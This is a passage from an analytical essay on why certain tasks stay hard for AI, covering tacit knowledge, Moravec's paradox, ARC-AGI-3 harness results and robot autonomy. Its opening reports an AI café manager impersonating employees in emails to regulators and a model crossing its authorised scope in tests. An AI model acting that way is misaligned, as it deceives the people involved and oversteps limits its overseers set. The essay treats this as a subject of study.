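An instruction also leaves out most of what the worker must not do. Nobody tells a café manager not to write to the authorities in an employee's name, but PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators within its first two weeks. We can't tell from the emails alone whether Mona failed to recognise that this was wrong, or recognised it and put the café's paperwork first.

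The same question arises with much more capable agents. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the limits were implicit, the model may have misread what its instructions allowed, which would support the argument about unstated details. If the limits were explicit, or if the model could correctly say beforehand that an action was off limits and then took it anyway, the problem was that it did not respect the limit. The public reports don't give enough detail to show which happened.

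The two failures need different remedies. An agent that misunderstands its limits should improve when someone explains them more fully or when it gets better at inferring what people want. Explaining a limit does little for an agent that already understands it and crosses it to finish the job, and greater ability could make that agent more dangerous. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking the agent whether an action is permitted, when it has nothing to gain from a wrong answer, and comparing its answer with what it does at work.

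## Rival explanations of which tasks stay hard

By autumn 2026 machines could answer pronoun questions about as well as people and drive taxis around Phoenix, but they couldn't reliably tidy a bedroom or run a shop at a profit. Autor argued that some tasks are hard because they depend on knowledge nobody can put into words. Others say the hard tasks use skills refined over a very long period of evolution, have too little training data, or take place where small mistakes do damage. One critic doubts that there is a pattern to explain. Because a theory can easily be fitted to known results, a useful explanation should also predict which tasks machines will learn next.

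### Unwritten knowledge, once machines could learn

Autor's 2014 argument relied on programmers having to state every step of a task. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) described AI as the reverse of that kind of software. AI learns tacit knowledge well from examples, but it "does not respect rules", and Autor wouldn't trust it with facts and numbers. He compared conventional software to a classical musician who plays only the notes on the page, and AI to a jazz musician who improvises.

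Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, go further, writing that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". In their example, a medical program uses ten variables to tell conditions apart. An older program could get better at weighing those ten, but it would never discover that an eleventh also mattered. Modern machine learning can find the eleventh variable in the data, though it usually can't explain to a doctor what it has learned. Autor calls this inability to explain "Polanyi's revenge".

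The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati had already used that phrase for a different problem. He complained that AI researchers had become so attached to learning from examples that they made machines relearn things people could have told them. One team had a system learn Rubik's cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. Kambhampati compared this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching. On his account, machines can have trouble even with tasks that someone has explained, whereas Polanyi's paradox concerns tasks that nobody can explain.

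Robots have trouble scrubbing a pan, a skill nobody can fully describe. But machines have also had trouble where the rules were written down: the law states exactly when to stop for a school bus, and Luna had written its own handbook on lateness. Unlike many of the systems Kambhampati had in mind, language models do accept written advice, and checklists helped Anthropic's shop. His complaint now applies mainly to whether a model uses a rule at the right moment, the ability Brachman and Levesque call common sense.

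Autor's revised explanation now implies that tasks should stay hard when examples are scarce, whether or not anyone can describe them, since machines may learn unwritten knowledge from examples. In 2024 he still thought that robots doing physical work in unpredictable places were a distant prospect, and he cited self-driving cars as evidence. Working the pedals and steering wheel was trivial, he wrote, but responding to pedestrians, road hazards and bad weather remained "profoundly challenging". Waymo's cars have since handled much of this, though snow remains an exception. Companies can record millions of miles of driving, but nobody has comparable recordings of people installing breaker boxes or fitting catheters, two of Autor's other examples.

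### Moravec's paradox, evolution and data

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who described the paradox in a 1988 book, explained it by evolution. Natural selection has had up to a billion years to build knowledge of the physical world into the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people aren't very good at it yet, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them.

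Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, finds this incomplete, because basic communication is old too and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, sets out a fuller argument:

1. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes.
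2. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. Two bits per pair would make it 750 megabytes, but the connections would still need more than 100,000 times as much space. Genes therefore can't specify the connections. They can specify the brain's general design, its way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.
3. The brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second. Over roughly the first 30 years of life, or a billion seconds, that comes to between 10^23 and 10^25. The leading AI systems already use more computing power than this, and far more data. Where people still do better, the brain must have better methods.
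4. Evolution has had the most opportunity to improve those methods for skills that are both old and valuable, such as seeing and handling objects. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it. General reasoning is valuable but new.
5. AI should therefore first take over tasks that evolution did little to prepare people for, especially if there is far more training data than a person could see in a lifetime.

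Nobody can measure directly how much evolution has improved a skill, so Erdil suggests estimating it from how much people with equal training differ. He thinks evolution has removed most of the variation in the skills it has improved the most. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's body uses energy ten times as efficiently as anyone else's. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand out, so they think chess is harder than picking up a cup. One reader objected that walking only seems easy because nobody remembers learning it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why nearly everyone who practises walking becomes good at it, while few people who practise chess do.

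In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would make early progress in the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing, music, digital art, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected AI to take longer to do the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Mathematics has gone as he predicted. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Robots are also worse at moving household objects than at choosing them, which fits his account. Judging by Claudius and Luna, AI has done less well at management, though Erdil had warned that good data would be especially scarce there.

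Evidence from robots supports the part about data more than the part about evolution. Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics, told Scientific American that, for tasks such as using a key, "apparently you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works". Anthropic found that language models handle objects far better through a network already trained on robot movements than by controlling a robot arm directly. If recordings of movement make this much difference, a shortage of them was a large part of the problem. Evolution may mainly explain why a child needs so few examples.

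Driving is a poor test of Erdil's account because it relies on perceptual skills that evolved long ago, but there is also a great deal of data on it. Erdil doesn't specify how much data makes up for how much evolution, so his account could have fit either success or failure at automating driving.

### Common sense as the ability to carry out a plan

Erdil discussed common sense with his colleague Matthew Barnett, who expected faster progress, in a conversation that Epoch AI published around spring 2025. Erdil argued that common sense shouldn't mean knowing a lot about the world, because language models already knew more than most people. He said they lacked the ability to carry out simple plans competently and change them when circumstances changed.

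Erdil's main example was Claude playing Pokémon Red. Claude had been trained on so many walkthroughs that it could probably have told a stuck player what to do, but it needed roughly 72 hours to get out of one cave. Erdil noticed that when models went through the wrong door in such games, they often attributed the problem to a broken game rather than to their own mistake.

He also described two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limitations of language models. In one, a single file in a numbered row contains a password, and looking inside a file costs a dollar. If a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that one were empty, they all would be. Even models built for complex reasoning opened files at random. In the other puzzle, the password is worth $3 and is equally likely to be in any of ten files.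 Searching until it turns up costs, on average,

(1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 dollars

so the sensible choice is not to look. The models usually started opening files anyway.

Barnett expected models to solve this general class of problem within a few years, while Erdil expected it to take longer. Erdil compared progress to a series of puzzles in which models solve the old ones and then fail at new ones that a person would find no harder. He saw no clear trend in planning and acting to extrapolate. His median estimate was about 30 years until AI could do any job that a person can do remotely.

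In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30 per cent chance of it happening within ten. Much of the essay is about money. He estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year in wages, and that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. He expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000. His argument is about when AI will do all remote work, so it doesn't help much in predicting which parts will be hardest.

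The essay also makes an argument about particular tasks. Erdil says computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that agents do. Their advantage shrinks as the work gets closer to what the brain does well. Rivière and Denain report that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, which is consistent with Erdil's argument.

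Erdil also said what would change his mind. He would be impressed if models suddenly got much better at existing Pokémon games, and more so if they could play new ones without having seen a walkthrough. Such progress would matter more to him than further revenue growth. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but that game is a remake of Pokémon Red with plenty of walkthroughs, so it is a weaker test than a game the model can't have read about.

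### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of games of this kind. An agent gets no instructions and has to explore an unfamiliar game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The official scores come from unpublished games, all of which human testers solved.

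| Model | When reported (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, later rescored | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | September | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

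A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness in the table lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, the other harness in the table, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's method of compressing older parts of a long session.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects it to the test. On the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it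 avoids settings specific to one provider to keep comparisons fair.

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is the fair comparison over time. In six months, the best models became far better at working out unfamiliar games without retaining their reasoning from one move to the next, a restriction human players don't face. But doing well under this restriction also requires a model to write useful notes, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from understanding the games better.

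The 99.9 per cent shows what Astra can do when its developer manages its memory, and customers are more likely to use it that way. It doesn't show an improvement over Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web had made this comparison itself, as it admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Keeping what it had worked out evidently helped Astra more than thinking for longer at each step. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

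These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the data explanation, in which a model can do only what people have written about or recorded. No one had published a walkthrough of these games. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned their mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This looks like the explicit model of a situation that Marcus and Davis thought language models lacked, at least for a small world with fixed rules. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

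A less simple version of the explanation could still be right. Developers can write many practice games and have a model learn from its scores, so that the test games would be new examples of a familiar kind of task. The test scores don't show how much of this practice Astra had. Erdil had said that a trillion words or word pieces of models making and following plans would probably solve the problem, and that the hard part was producing them. But he had guessed that some other ability would arrive before competent planning and acting. If ARC-AGI-3 measures that competence, he was too pessimistic about the timing, and Barnett was closer.

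It measures only part of it, however. Astra still did badly at managing whole situations in the simulated home that Mao and colleagues built. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a different kind of game, a complex board game, to test whether AI can learn from experience. The first results suggested that AI struggles to do so, but Astra came out two months later, so they don't show how it would do.

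### Whether there is a pattern at all

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would compare how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines. Researchers instead remember the interesting cases. Football is easy for people and hard for machines, so it makes a good challenge. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines, so it makes a good product. Few people discuss noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, or predicting hit songs, which is hard for both.

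Looking only at tasks on which people and machines differ can be misleading. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is +0.6, so tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines. But among the 20 tasks that are easy for only one of them, the correlation is −1, which would suggest that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

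The debate about common sense has the same bias. Levesque chose the task of working out what a pronoun refers to, and Autor chose organizing a closet, because these tasks were easy for people and hard for computers. The later history of these tasks shows whether they stayed hard, but it can't show that tasks that are easy for people are generally hard for machines.

Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for computers. The programs Moravec admired handled tasks like planning how to stack blocks, where a programmer could state every rule. Reasoning about a legal case or a scientific question requires common sense. Believers in the paradox count common sense among the hard abilities, so they can't also claim that reasoning in general is easy.

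He adds that the paradox didn't help predict the breakthrough in computer vision. Recognising objects was a standard example of something machines couldn't do until about 2012, when performance improved dramatically. Most of the scientific ideas behind the improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers had only recently begun to use graphics chips for AI. Narayanan thinks robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so telling plumbers their jobs are safe may give them false comfort.

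His criticism of the popular version of the paradox is convincing. It applies less to Erdil's version. Erdil thinks the tasks that are hard for people would also be hard for machines if evolution hadn't favoured some skills over others, and he doesn't claim that the two kinds of difficulty are opposites. But nobody seems to have tested Erdil's version on a fair sample of tasks either. Researchers could draw tasks at random from job descriptions, rate each one by how much people's ability varies and how much data exists, and see which ones machines learn to do over the next few years.

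They should also record how much effort developers put into each task. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* raises the worry that developers may improve their models at coding and similar work while neglecting many other valuable fields. A task could then stay hard only because few people have worked on it. The same page notes that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, which suggests that much of the progress is general. But researchers also chose the benchmarks, and they probably left out neglected tasks.

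Narayanan tentatively offers another explanation, that tasks stay hard when a machine can't get quick and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from every result, but a legal program has no way to find out immediately which of a million arguments are good. This explanation fits recent progress well, because a computer can check some kinds of mathematical proof and a game shows whether the player has finished the level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already named the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a task using a feedback signal, as the year's main theme. Tidying a room provides no such signal, because only the people who live there can say whether the grinder is in the right place.

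### Controlled or forgiving surroundings

Rivière and Denain concluded from their survey of robots that autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving. Controlled surroundings correspond to Autor's environmental control. Forgiving surroundings can vary widely, but small errors do little harm there. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without anyone noticing, but an error that size would make it fail to pick up a glass.

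Plugging in cables shows how control over the surroundings affects a robot's task, even when the action is much the same. The battery maker CATL claims 99 per cent reliability for humanoid robots that insert connectors into battery packs, although the cables twist and sag. No robot had attempted the whole job of connecting a desktop computer's internal cables, where space is tight and it is hard to see.

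Rivière and Denain's examples of forgiving surroundings include the seabed, where vehicles inspect pipes, and Mars, where NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights. Mars is less familiar than a living room, but a helicopter there has plenty of empty space around it. Nobody on Earth could steer Ingenuity because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. By contrast, the best robot they found for assembling flat-pack furniture could only hold simple planks in position while a person put in the screws.

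Navigation fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. It is one of the oldest animal skills, much older than tool use, so by Erdil's reasoning it should be among the last that machines learn. But Rivière and Denain found it the most mature of the abilities they assessed. Tolerance for error explains this better, although small flying and wheeled machines also have the advantage of not needing to walk.

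Controlled surroundings also help with the shortage of data. In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, criticised Autor for treating environmental control and machine learning as separate solutions. He argued that engineers could simplify a setting first, then use data from it to train machines to work there more intelligently. Amazon did this with Vulcan, whose fixed stations gave it many similar attempts to learn from. Waymo's mapped streets and recorded driving are another example. The tasks that stay hard should then be those in places that nobody can simplify and that differ from one another, such as homes. Rivière and Denain accordingly regard transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck for robots.

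Their explanation is less useful when it's unclear beforehand what counts as forgiving. Driving is forgiving when a car is a few centimetres off the centre of its lane, but not when it hits a child. A driverless car can make driving more forgiving by stopping whenever its software has low confidence. That worked well until the San Francisco power cut, when some of the stopped cars blocked emergency vehicles.

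A robot putting items on a household shelf faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because misplacing bleach is much more dangerous than misplacing a mug. The movement is the same in both cases, so measuring the robot's accuracy won't show which mistake matters. The robot needs common sense to tell which items require care.
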